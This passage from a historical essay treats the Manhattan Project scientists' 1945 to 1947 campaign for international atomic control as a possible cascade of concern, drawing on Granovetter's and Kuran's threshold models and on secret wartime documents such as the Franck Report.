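# The atomic scientists' movement of 1945 to 1947 as a cascade of expert public concern

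## The bomb project and what a cascade of concern would look like

The atomic scientists' movement was a campaign by scientists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It began inside the project's laboratories in the last year of the war and became public after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Its members warned the public that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long. They called for international control of atomic energy, under which an authority above nations would run at least the dangerous parts. They also lobbied Congress to put a civilian commission, rather than the armed forces, in charge of atomic energy at home, and founded associations and a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

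Before August 1945 the scientists had said nothing about the bomb in public. By the end of the year many of them were giving speeches and lobbying in Washington. The change may have been a cascade, in which each person who speaks out makes it easier for the next. It may also have been a response to a common shock, in which case the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki would have led them to speak whether or not their colleagues did. If it was a cascade, the earlier silence may have hidden a great deal of worry that a small prompt could have brought into the open, whereas if it was only a shock, nothing short of the bombings would have had much effect. People now ask which explanation fits the AI researchers who have issued public warnings since 2023.

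### The Army's project and its laboratories

The Army took over the bomb work in the summer of 1942. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a short official history from the Department of Energy, describes how a program dominated by research scientists became a construction enterprise in which they played a supporting role. In September, Colonel Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, took command, and within days he was a brigadier general. He based his decisions on getting a bomb in time to use it in the current war. By the end of the war, he and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, most of it on unproven processes.

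The scientists worked at several sites with quite different jobs. At Columbia University in New York, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard had studied chain reactions in uranium since 1939. After Fermi left for Chicago in April 1942, the main work at Columbia was gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the rare isotope uranium-235 by passing a uranium gas through a fine barrier. The Chicago site was the Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab. *Manhattan Project*, a history page of the American Institute of Physics, traces it to January 1942, when the physicist Arthur Compton decided to gather the research on slow-neutron chain reactions there. That December, Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a stack of 400 tons of graphite laced with uranium. The chemist Glenn Seaborg and his group worked out how to separate plutonium, the other bomb material, from uranium that had been through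 a reactor.

Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was a factory town. The Army planned it for 13,000 people, and by the end of the war it was the fifth largest town in the state. Its plants separated uranium-235, and an experimental reactor there made plutonium. The full-size plutonium reactors were at Hanford, in Washington State. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and built the bomb under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Its first researchers arrived in March 1943.

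The Met Lab's scientists had a grievance almost from the start. They had invented the reactor and expected to see it through to production, but in 1942 they learned that a private company would build and run the plants instead. Gosling records their disappointment, which came years before anyone at Chicago objected to how the government meant to use the bomb. This is a reason to consider professional pride as a possible motive.

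### Compartmentalization

Groves ran the sites under a rule called compartmentalization, which meant that supervisors told each worker only what the job required. According to the Nuclear Museum's online history of the project, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Many employees found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

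Senior scientists had more freedom, and those at Los Alamos had the most. Groves first planned to put the laboratory's scientists in uniform. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he backed down because many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected. Oppenheimer then started a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project, and the two men agreed to admit the scientific staff but not technicians. In a memo reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Oppenheimer looked for a middle ground between the full exchange that most of the scientists wanted and Groves's need-to-know policy.

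The openness at Los Alamos did not extend beyond the laboratory. Groves forbade discussion of engineering details at the Met Lab or Oak Ridge, even when Los Alamos needed them. From December 1943, censors read all personal mail, and the security office monitored some long-distance calls. A scientist who wanted to visit another laboratory needed Oppenheimer's authorization and a clearance for the trip.

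The project still leaked information. The Army's internal history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which the movement founded. Two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union without knowing of each other. But leaks and espionage show little about how freely colleagues could compare opinions. A physicist in Chicago could learn over lunch what the people down the hall thought about the bomb, but had almost no lawful way to learn what people at Los Alamos thought.

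### The Interim Committee and its Scientific Panel

Scientists had one official channel to the people who would decide. In early May 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, with President Truman's approval, set up the Interim Committee to advise on using the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. It met eight times, starting on May 9, according to the Nuclear Museum. Besides Stimson and his alternate, George Harrison, its members were Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, who ran American war research; Ralph Bard of the Navy; William Clayton of the State Department; and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who represented Truman.

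Four physicists advised the committee as its Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. The panel was supposed to connect the working scientists with the policymakers. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* describes how badly this worked in Chicago. On June 2 Arthur Compton briefed the Met Lab on the committee's conclusions, and the scientists there responded by organizing a second opinion, the Franck report. The panel told the committee that it disagreed with the report.

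Compton, Lawrence and colleagues also wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems of atomic power. A younger scientist who shared that modesty, or merely thought his superiors did, had a reason to keep quiet apart from censorship.

Most of the dates below come from Gosling's official chronology, which has no entry for the scientists' associations or their magazine. He dates the "Prospectus on Nucleonics" to July 1944, but the finished text is usually dated to November.

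| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July to November 1944 | Met Lab scientists write the "Prospectus on Nucleonics," a paper on postwar atomic energy |
| September 30, 1944 | Bush and Conant urge international agreements to prevent an arms race |
| April 12, 1945 | Roosevelt dies; Stimson and Groves brief Truman on the bomb on April 25 |
| May 31 to June 1, 1945 | The Interim Committee discusses the bomb's use with its Scientific Panel and with industrialists |
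| June 1945 | Met Lab scientists submit the Franck report; the committee rejects its main proposal on June 21 |
| July 1945 | Project scientists vote in a ballot and sign petitions; Los Alamos tests a plutonium bomb on July 16 |
| August 6 and 9, 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan surrenders on August 14 |
| August 12, 1945 | The government releases the Smyth Report, a technical account of the project |
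| October 3, 1945 | Truman calls for quick passage of the May-Johnson bill on atomic energy |
| November 1945 | Scientists from the project's sites form the Federation of Atomic Scientists |
| December 1945 | The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* begins; Senator Brien McMahon introduces a rival bill on December 20 |
| June 14, 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents an American plan for international control to the United Nations |
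| July 1946 | The Army and Navy test two bombs at Bikini Atoll |
| August 1, 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, a version of McMahon's bill |
| January 1, 1947 | The civilian Atomic Energy Commission takes over from the Army; Baruch's plan is dead within weeks |

### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the idea of a cascade an exact form. It models choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the costs and benefits depend on how many others have already joined. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. For a scientist deciding whether to voice concern, it is the number of colleagues who must already be doing so.

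Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in. A newspaper would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

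In general, let *F(x)* be the share of the group with thresholds at or below *x*, and let *r(t)* be the share who have joined by time *t*. The share who join by the next step is then *r(t+1) = F[r(t)]*, and the process stops where *F(r) = r*. A small change in the distribution of thresholds can move this stopping point a long way. Granovetter took 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, roughly six people end up rioting, but just above that nearly everyone does. He concluded that observers should be very careful about inferring what people want from what a crowd does. A laboratory that stayed silent may have held almost the same mix of people as one that spoke out.

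Two complications in the paper matter a good deal for the bomb project. People give more weight to friends than to strangers. Take someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 have joined: he stays out. If he knows 20 of the 100, and 15 of those 20 have joined, and each friend counts double, he perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and goes in. Close-knit groups can therefore move when the overall numbers would not predict it. (The effect can run the other way too. In Granovetter's simulations, friendship ties usually stopped the full 100-person riot at a single rioter.)

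The other complication is that people at different places may form separate crowds. Suppose that many crowds of 100 gather, each drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 37% of them will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain exactly one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%. So in about half the crowds at most one person acts, while in others the riot may spread to everyone, and the difference is due only to chance in who joined each crowd. Compartmentalization split the project's scientists into separate crowds like these. If Chicago protested and another site did not, the reason might be a deep difference between the laboratories or just the chance that Szilard was at Chicago.

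Thresholds are descriptive, and Granovetter says openly that he does not ask where people's preferences come from. This is easy to forget once the model is popular. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complains that important things were lost between Granovetter's paper and the theory that Twitter caused the Arab Spring.

### Private and public opinion

The economist Timur Kuran offered an explanation of what lies behind a threshold. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he asked why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including the revolutionaries. His answer starts from the gap between what people believe and what they say when others can hold it against them. He calls these private and public preferences, though they could also be called private and public opinion. A person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret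 ballot.

A person deciding what to say weighs the punishment or lost rewards for saying something unpopular against the discomfort of compromising their integrity by hiding their view. That discomfort grows with the gap between the public statement and the private belief. Kuran writes the person's utility as *V = R(y) + N(y | x)*, where *x* is the private opinion, *y* the public one, *R* the effect on reputation and *N* the satisfaction of being honest. *R* depends on how many others publicly hold the same position, so dissent harms a person's reputation less as more people dissent. If everyone faces the same rewards and penalties, the people with the strongest private convictions switch first, and those with weaker convictions follow as the number of dissenters grows.

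Kuran then distinguishes three things that can set the process off, all of which happened to the scientists within a few months in 1945.

A shift in private opinion toward dissent helps prepare a wave of public dissent but cannot start one. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population is completely committed to the opposition, yet nobody speaks because each would be speaking alone. By this reasoning, horror at Hiroshima would not have been enough by itself to start the scientists' movement.

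Thresholds for speaking out fall when speaking becomes safer or silence becomes less comfortable. Such a change can both make a wave of public concern possible and start it. The end of the war and the release of the Smyth Report may have been changes of this kind.

Under the right conditions, a wave can start merely because people learn that more of their colleagues agree with them than they had supposed. In the same example, the whole population switches if people believe that just over 15% are already on the other side, but the shift dies out if they believe the share is below 15%. A ballot or a petition could start such a wave without changing anyone's opinion about the bomb.

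The model fits scientists imperfectly. Kuran assumes that each person's effect on the outcome is so small that he ignores it. That is reasonable for a citizen of Tehran but much less so for a Nobel laureate who can get an appointment with a cabinet secretary. Some scientists surely spoke because they thought it would work. Numbers also probably protected scientists from punishment less than they protect rioters. A rioter is safer in a large crowd because the police cannot catch everyone, but the Army had a file on every scientist and could identify each one who broke secrecy laws. Numbers still gave scientists some protection, since Groves could hardly dismiss a whole laboratory.

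Pluralistic ignorance is the state in which many people share a view but each wrongly thinks that few others do. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), which applies his theory to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, credits the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport in 1924 and the name to Richard Schanck in 1932. Granovetter had already noticed that it can stop a cascade. Enough people may have made up their minds to meet everyone else's threshold, but they keep the decision to themselves, so nobody else acts on it. Compartmentalization could produce pluralistic ignorance between laboratories even if everyone inside each laboratory talked freely.

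Its opposite is common knowledge, which everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Suppose a laboratory director tells ten scientists, one at a time, that eight of the ten are worried. Each now has the right number, but none can tell whether the others have it, so none can count on the others' support. If the director reads the same number aloud at a meeting, each knows that the rest heard it too. So it matters whether a ballot's results circulated or went into a safe.

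### Ten scientists

A small example shows how hard it can be to tell a cascade from a shock. Ten scientists are privately worried, and each will say so once a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. In each round, everyone whose threshold has been met speaks.

| Case | Number speaking after each round |
|---|---|
| Thresholds as given | 1, 2, then no change |
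| Every threshold falls by one, with a floor of zero | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Every threshold falls to zero | 10 |
| Thresholds as given, but someone talks the most cautious scientist into speaking at the start | 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 |

In the original group, two people speak and the rest stay silent because each needs at least three others to speak first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that a cascade reaches everyone if and only if, for every number *L* from zero up to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* people have thresholds of *L* or lower. The original group fails this condition at *L* = 2, since exactly two people have thresholds of 2 or lower.

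If every threshold falls by one step, the gap disappears and all ten people speak. A single event that affected everyone equally, such as the end of the war, could cause that fall. But only two of the ten would have spoken if everyone else had stayed silent, while the other eight needed others to speak first. If every threshold instead falls to zero, the same ten people speak, but none of them has influenced another. An observer who saw only the beginning and the end could not tell these cases apart. Cascade and shock are therefore not entirely separate explanations, and it makes more sense to ask how many of the scientists who spoke would have done so alone.

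If an organizer gets one silent scientist in the stalled group to speak, the other seven will speak too, even though nobody's opinion or risk has changed.

Real people do not wait for an exact number. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the sharp threshold with a probability that rises smoothly as the number of participants approaches it, and let people drop out again. They found that a little individual randomness makes the group's behavior more predictable, because somebody soon jumps a small gap by accident. Apply the less noisy of their two main settings to the stalled group, where 20% are speaking and the next two people want 30%. Each of those two has about a 12% chance of speaking in any round, so there is about a 22% chance that at least one does. On this view a silence that depends on one missing person should not last long. One that lasts for years more likely rests on something heavier,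 such as a large penalty or a real lack of concern. (Their effects grow stronger in larger groups, so ten people is a rough illustration.)

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative to a cascade is a common shock. Granovetter borrows Max Weber's example of people on a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They act together because each of them is getting wet, though Granovetter adds that even here some people probably look around first. He says a threshold model has in effect failed when nearly all thresholds are at 0% or 100%, because almost nobody's behavior then depends on anyone else's.

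The lifting of a legal ban can look just like a shock, but the reason for the earlier silence is different. Scientists who had been forbidden to speak may already have had fully formed views and been waiting for permission. Secrecy rules kept them from talking to newspapers but not from writing to their own superiors, so a worried scientist could leave written evidence of his concern without breaking any law.

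Explaining the movement by recruitment emphasizes a few energetic organizers who call meetings, write letters and raise money. Historians and activists often prefer this kind of account to one about impersonal forces. The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall* makes the case for 1989, which Kuran explains by hidden opinions, and points to Solidarity's strikes in Poland and earlier marches in Hungary. Both accounts can be right, since organizers need people who are nearly ready to act. But if the movement appeared only where organizers went, that would favor the recruitment account.

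Another possible explanation is that scientists were defending their professional interests. On this account, they mobilized because the Army proposed to keep controlling their research in peacetime, with prison terms for security violations, and the danger of atomic war was a secondary theme or a useful argument. Met Lab scientists' resentment over losing the production plants in 1942 makes this somewhat plausible.

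Finally, there may have been an information cascade, in which people infer the danger itself from others' alarm. It is easy to confuse with the threshold cascade described so far, in which people already hold the view and others' speech makes it safer to say. If each scientist starts with no opinion either way, studies the evidence alone and reads it correctly two times in three, an information cascade can begin with just two people. The first announces that the danger is serious. The second does too, which shows that his own reading also pointed to danger, assuming he would have gone with it in a tie. The third scientist's reading is reassuring, but with two readings against one the odds still favor danger by two to one, so he sensibly joins the alarm. Everyone after him does the same, whatever their own evidence, so the alarm of a hundred scientists is no stronger evidence of danger than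 the alarm of the first two. Granovetter comes close to this when he discusses rumors, where the threshold is the number of people one must hear a story from before believing it. This could have happened among the bomb scientists even though they understood the weapon better than anyone, because on Soviet intentions, or how soon other countries would catch up, most of them had little to go on except what colleagues said.

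The explanations lead to different expectations on four points that surviving records can speak to.

| Explanation | Private opinion beforehand | Order of speakers | Contact between groups | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold cascade | Worry is common but hidden, and people underrate how many share it | The most convinced and least exposed go first, the cautious last | Speech spreads along personal ties; isolated sites lag | When some fall silent, those who relied on them follow |
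| Common shock | Little worry until the event | Nearly everyone together | Irrelevant; isolated sites move at the same time | Everyone cools together as the event recedes |
| Lifted ban | Worry is strong and shows in secret papers | Everyone on the day of release, on permitted subjects only | Irrelevant | Speech stops if the ban returns |
| Organizers | Mixed, with many mild sympathizers | Follows the organizers' meetings and travels | Runs through a few people | Activity drops when organizers leave or money runs out, while opinions stay put |
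| Professional interests | Complaints about control of research outweigh fear of war | Those whose work a bill would touch most go first | Runs through professional ties, with bursts when bills appear | Activity ends once scientists get acceptable terms |
| Information cascade | Unsure or unworried; opinion changes after hearing others | The best informed or most respected go first | Essential; later speakers repeat earlier ones' reasons | Sudden, when credible contrary news arrives |

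The order in which scientists spoke is probably the weakest of these tests. Granovetter suggests estimating a person's threshold from how many others acted before him, but calls the procedure tautological because it will find a series of thresholds in any sequence, including ten people opening umbrellas a second apart. A scientist may also have spoken late because he was ill or because no reporter called. Contact between groups is a more promising test, because the Army had kept the laboratories apart until the news broke. If scientists at separate sites began to organize in the same week without having heard from each other, influence between sites cannot explain how they started, though influence within each site still might.

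Evidence on private opinion is the most valuable and the easiest to get wrong. Kuran argues that an unforeseen revolution looks inevitable afterward because it exposes hidden conflicts and because people project later knowledge onto the past. A physicist who recalled in 1960 that everyone at the laboratory had been worried in 1944 may have been reporting a real hidden consensus, or his knowledge of Hiroshima may have colored his memory. Documents that he and his colleagues wrote before August 6, 1945 are free of this hindsight because none of them yet knew what would happen.

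## What scientists wrote in secret before Hiroshima

Several Manhattan Project scientists wrote down their fears about the bomb well before August 1945. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist famous for his model of the atom, took his fears to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944.

### Bohr, Roosevelt and Churchill

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, learned in England what the Americans were building, and went on to Los Alamos with the British mission. Oppenheimer explained Bohr's thinking in a 1964 talk, which Meade (2023) edited as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Bohr did not expect the alliance with the Soviet Union to outlast the war and so foresaw an arms race. He thought that no system of control could work unless countries opened their laboratories and factories to one another, and he knew how hard the Soviet government would find that. He therefore wanted the Americans and British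 to approach the Soviets while they were still allies.

In *Bohr Letter to UN*, Bohr (1950) quoted his wartime memoranda. On July 3, 1944, he warned that without an agreement on control, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security." By March 24, 1945, he was predicting that production would become simple enough for any great industrial country. He wanted every major technical enterprise, including military ones, to be open to international control, and a standing committee of experts to keep the rules up to date. He also warned that the approach would look like coercion if it came late.

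Bohr's meeting with Churchill in the spring of 1944 went so badly that Bohr could hardly speak, and he tried again in writing on May 22, in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944). Roosevelt saw him in late August, after the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter had interceded for him, and Bohr came away encouraged. A few weeks later the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. In their note of the meeting, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (tube alloys was the British code name for the project), they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians." Bohr's suggestion that Western and Soviet scientists might prepare the ground had especially angered Churchill, according to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024). Churchill told his science adviser that Bohr was "very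 near the edge of mortal crimes."

Oppenheimer thought that the two leaders had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a private talk with Stalin, not a public announcement. Vannevar Bush also misunderstood him. He wrote on September 22, in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), that he believed Bohr's ideas involved immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by the British and Americans alone. Bush also assured the President that a group of "somewhat disgruntled" physicists, who had earlier taken their ideas outside the project, had shown no recent sign of doing so again. He reported in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and Groves had agreed on September 23 that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet about the more secret matters.

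When Einstein learned that Bohr had failed, he suggested that the two of them inform leading scientists they knew in other countries. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, reports that Bohr declined because he felt they should respect wartime security. Bohr was worried, and few people had a better chance of being heard, but he kept to official channels.

### Los Alamos

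At Los Alamos, Bohr had long discussions with his colleagues, which von Hippel credits with spreading Bohr's concerns among the physicists. But the discussions did not make people want to stop working on the bomb. In the talk that Meade edited, Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr made the enterprise seem hopeful when it often looked macabre. A physicist who accepted Bohr's argument could be frightened of the bomb and still want to finish it, believing it might force nations to cooperate. The scientists' continued work is therefore poor evidence that they were unconcerned.

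They were also very busy. Byers notes that few of them questioned whether to go on, even with Germany nearly beaten and Japan known to lack the resources for a bomb. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at the laboratory, said with regret near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had helped start the British bomb program, did stop working on the bomb. He had come to Los Alamos with the British because he feared a Nazi bomb. In 1944, by his account, Groves told a dinner group that the purpose of the project was now to "subdue" the Soviet Union. American intelligence had meanwhile concluded that Germany had no serious bomb program, and Rotblat left. Von Hippel calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His departure is documented, but the explanation comes from Rotblat himself,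 who was a well-known campaigner against nuclear weapons by the time he gave it. He did not protest publicly when he left, and he returned to Britain, where he worked on medical uses of radiation.

### The Jeffries report

Scientists at the Met Lab had solved most of their main problems by 1944, so they had more time to think about the future. That July Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from industry, wrote to Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, to propose a prospectus on the postwar uses of atomic energy. He expected the field to boom as the aircraft industry had with war spending. A committee that included Fermi and the physicist James Franck took up the idea, and its secretary, Robert Mulliken, drafted the "Prospectus on Nucleonics," usually called the Jeffries report. The committee gave it to Compton on November 18, 1944.

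Historians of the scientists' movement usually read the report as an early version of the movement's program, because the committee hoped for a peaceful postwar order with international regulation of atomic weapons. Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, argues that it was also a plan for a new field of research. The committee coined the word "nucleonics," by analogy with electronics, and discussed at length who should run and fund the field.

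Its members disagreed about the role of industry. The chemical engineer Miles Leverett wanted to open the field to companies, partly to guarantee future military supremacy. Lothar Nordheim, a theoretical physicist, feared private monopoly and thought that scientists would be the only group "with real information and no direct bias." He wanted generous public funding for basic research, without compartmentalization. The final text assigned basic research to universities and special laboratories, military work to government programs, and the rest to an independent industry.

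Eilbert's reading gives some support to the view that scientists mobilized to defend their professional interests. Nine months before Hiroshima, and before Congress had a bill on atomic energy, senior people at Chicago were already working out how to keep their freedom and their funding. But this is hardly evidence against their fear of war. If Bohr was right that safety required openness, permanent military secrecy would harm both physicists' careers and peace, and a physicist could sincerely oppose it for both reasons.

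He also explains why the surviving papers should be read with care. The University of Chicago's archive files the Jeffries report under "Atomic Scientists' Movement," and its archivists spend the most effort on collections that researchers already use. Alice Kimball Smith, the movement's first major historian, reprinted the report without its first three sections, which cover the science. Because of these choices, someone who searches the files for the origins of a protest movement will probably find them.

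John Simpson, a physicist in his twenties at Chicago, recalled that he and other younger scientists there discussed the bomb's consequences from 1944 onward, unaware that their seniors Franck and Szilard were doing the same. According to Byers, the Army ordered the scientists to meet only in twos and threes, so they booked a small room with a large anteroom, where everyone "waiting" for the meeting could talk. If Simpson's memory is right (he wrote decades later), there was some pluralistic ignorance between junior and senior scientists in the same laboratory.

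### Szilard's meeting with Byrnes

In March 1945 Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of the chain reaction, wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt. He argued that the bomb's use in the current war mattered less than its effect on the United States in the years afterward. He warned that an enemy could smuggle bombs across the long American coastline in peacetime, truck them into the cities and set them off later. Einstein wrote a letter to get Szilard an appointment, but Roosevelt died on April 12 with the letter unopened on his desk.

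Szilard then tried to reach Truman, whose staff sent him to James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State, in Spartanburg, South Carolina. He went in late May with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky of the Met Lab. As Szilard remembered it, Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought American possession of the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable." Szilard said afterward that the world would be better off if he had been born in America and become Secretary of State, and Byrnes had been born in Hungary and become a physicist.

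The account of the conversation is Szilard's own, but the memorandum shows what he thought in March. He was already worried before Germany surrendered on May 8, so his concern did not arise only because the original enemy had been beaten. Byrnes then recommended at the Interim Committee's June 1 meeting that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible.

### The Franck report

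The fullest of the secret papers followed ten days later. After his June 2 briefing at the Met Lab, Arthur Compton let Franck organize a study of the bomb's social and political implications. Franck was a German refugee and Nobel laureate who had agreed to work in Germany's poison gas program during the First World War. The other six members of his committee were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. Rabinowitch drafted the report and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan. The report was sixteen pages long, and its six copies carried a stamp citing the Espionage Act.

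Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began *The Franck Report* by explaining why physicists were writing about politics. They claimed no authority on national or international policy. But the war had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind knew nothing about, and they thought this gave them a duty to speak up. The committee thought that atomic scientists, unlike earlier scientists, could not disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, because the danger was so much greater and science could promise no adequate defense.

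They then considered ways the United States might try to stay safe without an agreement. They argued that secrecy would fail within a few years. The British already knew most of what the Americans knew, the French would catch up quickly, and the Russians had understood the basic facts in 1940. In peacetime, the project's scientists would scatter to universities and continue related work.

The United States also could not control the world's uranium supply. The largest known deposits were in Western hands, but the old mines in Czechoslovakia were outside Western control, and the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, very likely had large deposits of its own.

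America's industrial strength would give it more and better bombs than any other country, but a larger stockpile would not prevent a devastating first blow, because an attacker could hide bombs in American cities in advance and explode them together. The committee expected that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton could destroy over ten square miles of a city. Without an agreement, the only protection they could see was to disperse the country's industry and the people of its large cities. They admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult, but they made it look a little easier than it was by greatly overstating the area of the United States, which they gave as about six million square miles.

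The Franck Report predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration that the weapon existed. Other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even if the United States kept working hard. The forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, though it had help from spies at Los Alamos.

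The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, prior to any use on Japan. Nations would have to trust one another to agree on control, it argued, and few would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and then used it without warning. The committee also doubted that the first bombs would end the war, since ordinary bombing had already burned most of Japan's large cities. After the demonstration, the United States might still use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. As a guide to public opinion, the committee cited polls in which Americans opposed using poison gas even if it would shorten the war.

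The committee also had an argument for holding back that was meant for readers who thought international control was hopeless. If a race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start as long as possible. The first stage of production, which depended on separating uranium-235, had taken about three years. A second stage, just beginning, would turn common uranium and thorium into bomb material and yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then it was better to let other countries work from guesswork, without proof that the bomb exploded. If the race was inevitable, even a harmless demonstration might be a mistake. The committee allowed for one exception. If the public would not pay for further research without a demonstration, the United States could lose its lead by delaying, because enough might leak out to start the race anyway.

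The case against a surprise attack therefore held whether or not one believed in international control, which made it an attractive argument to put to skeptical officials. It was weakest on the war still being fought. The committee acknowledged that using the bomb might save American lives and judged that the later harm might be greater, but it did not try to estimate either.

The Franck Report suggested two levels of control. The simpler was to ration uranium ore, with agents of an international board living at the mines and each country receiving too little to separate isotopes on a large scale. That would also rule out nuclear power. The more ambitious was to allow unlimited production but account for every pound of uranium mined, and perhaps of thorium too. Countries might also have to dilute their bomb material with other isotopes, so that making it usable again would require a process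 that took two or three years to develop. No paper agreement would be enough, and any obstruction of the inspectors should count as breaking the treaty.

The concern for research found throughout the Jeffries report also appears in a sentence near the end, where the committee asked that any system allow as much freedom for peaceful work as was safe.

### How officials received it

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a covering note complaining that the committee had mentioned neither the probable net saving of lives nor the danger that, if the bomb was not used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. Byers says he was wrong on both points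 and suspects that he meant to weaken the report's effect. The report does raise the question of lives, though Compton could fairly have said that it did so only briefly.

The Scientific Panel replied four days later. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), its four physicists reported that their colleagues' opinions were "not unanimous" and ranged from a purely technical demonstration to whatever military use would best induce surrender. They were closer to the second view and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." By Compton's account, Lawrence was reluctant and the others persuaded him. The panel also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it.

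Von Hippel objects that Stimson's committee asked the Panel the wrong question, which was whether a demonstration could be as effective as bombing cities in making Japan surrender. Franck's committee had been asking what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack. The Panel mentioned international relations but mostly answered the officials' question. Neither the Panel nor Franck's committee claimed expertise in politics. The Panel took that as a reason to defer, while Franck's committee thought that its knowledge of the danger obliged it to speak anyway.

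On June 21 the Interim Committee sided with the Panel. According to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, the Committee wanted the bomb used as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings. It had reached much the same view on June 1, but the scientists may not have known this when they wrote. Accounts differ on how much Compton told them on June 2, and Byers thinks he left out the advice to use the bomb immediately. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, finds that neither the Committee nor the Panel seriously considered the proposals for control.

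Some officials were worried too. At the first meeting of the Interim Committee, Stimson warned that the bomb might become "a Frankenstein which would eat us up," according to the Nuclear Museum. The scientists could not know this. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded them, because they could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody, but they never got any reaction.

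### What the Army cut

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to release the Franck Report, as part of the campaign for civilian control. The officer who forwarded the request guessed the scientists wanted to show that they had seen the problems before the bombs fell. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) traced the eight changes the Army required before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* could print the text that May.

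Some cuts had a technical purpose. The censors removed references to thorium, whose supply Groves was secretly trying to corner. They also changed the committee's statement that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb to "thousand," probably because the larger number hinted at a hydrogen bomb. Other cuts were purely political. The Army removed the warning that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement, and the closing plea to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range policy. It also replaced a remark that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" with a milder phrase about military tactics.

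The censors covered one sentence with both ink and typed x's, but Wellerstein managed to read it in 2014 from an original in the National Archives. In it, the committee feared that an unannounced attack might lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany," though Wellerstein is not quite certain he read "nascent" correctly.

So the public read a softened version in 1946. The archival copy is a much better source for what the scientists thought in June 1945.

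### Why they kept quiet in public

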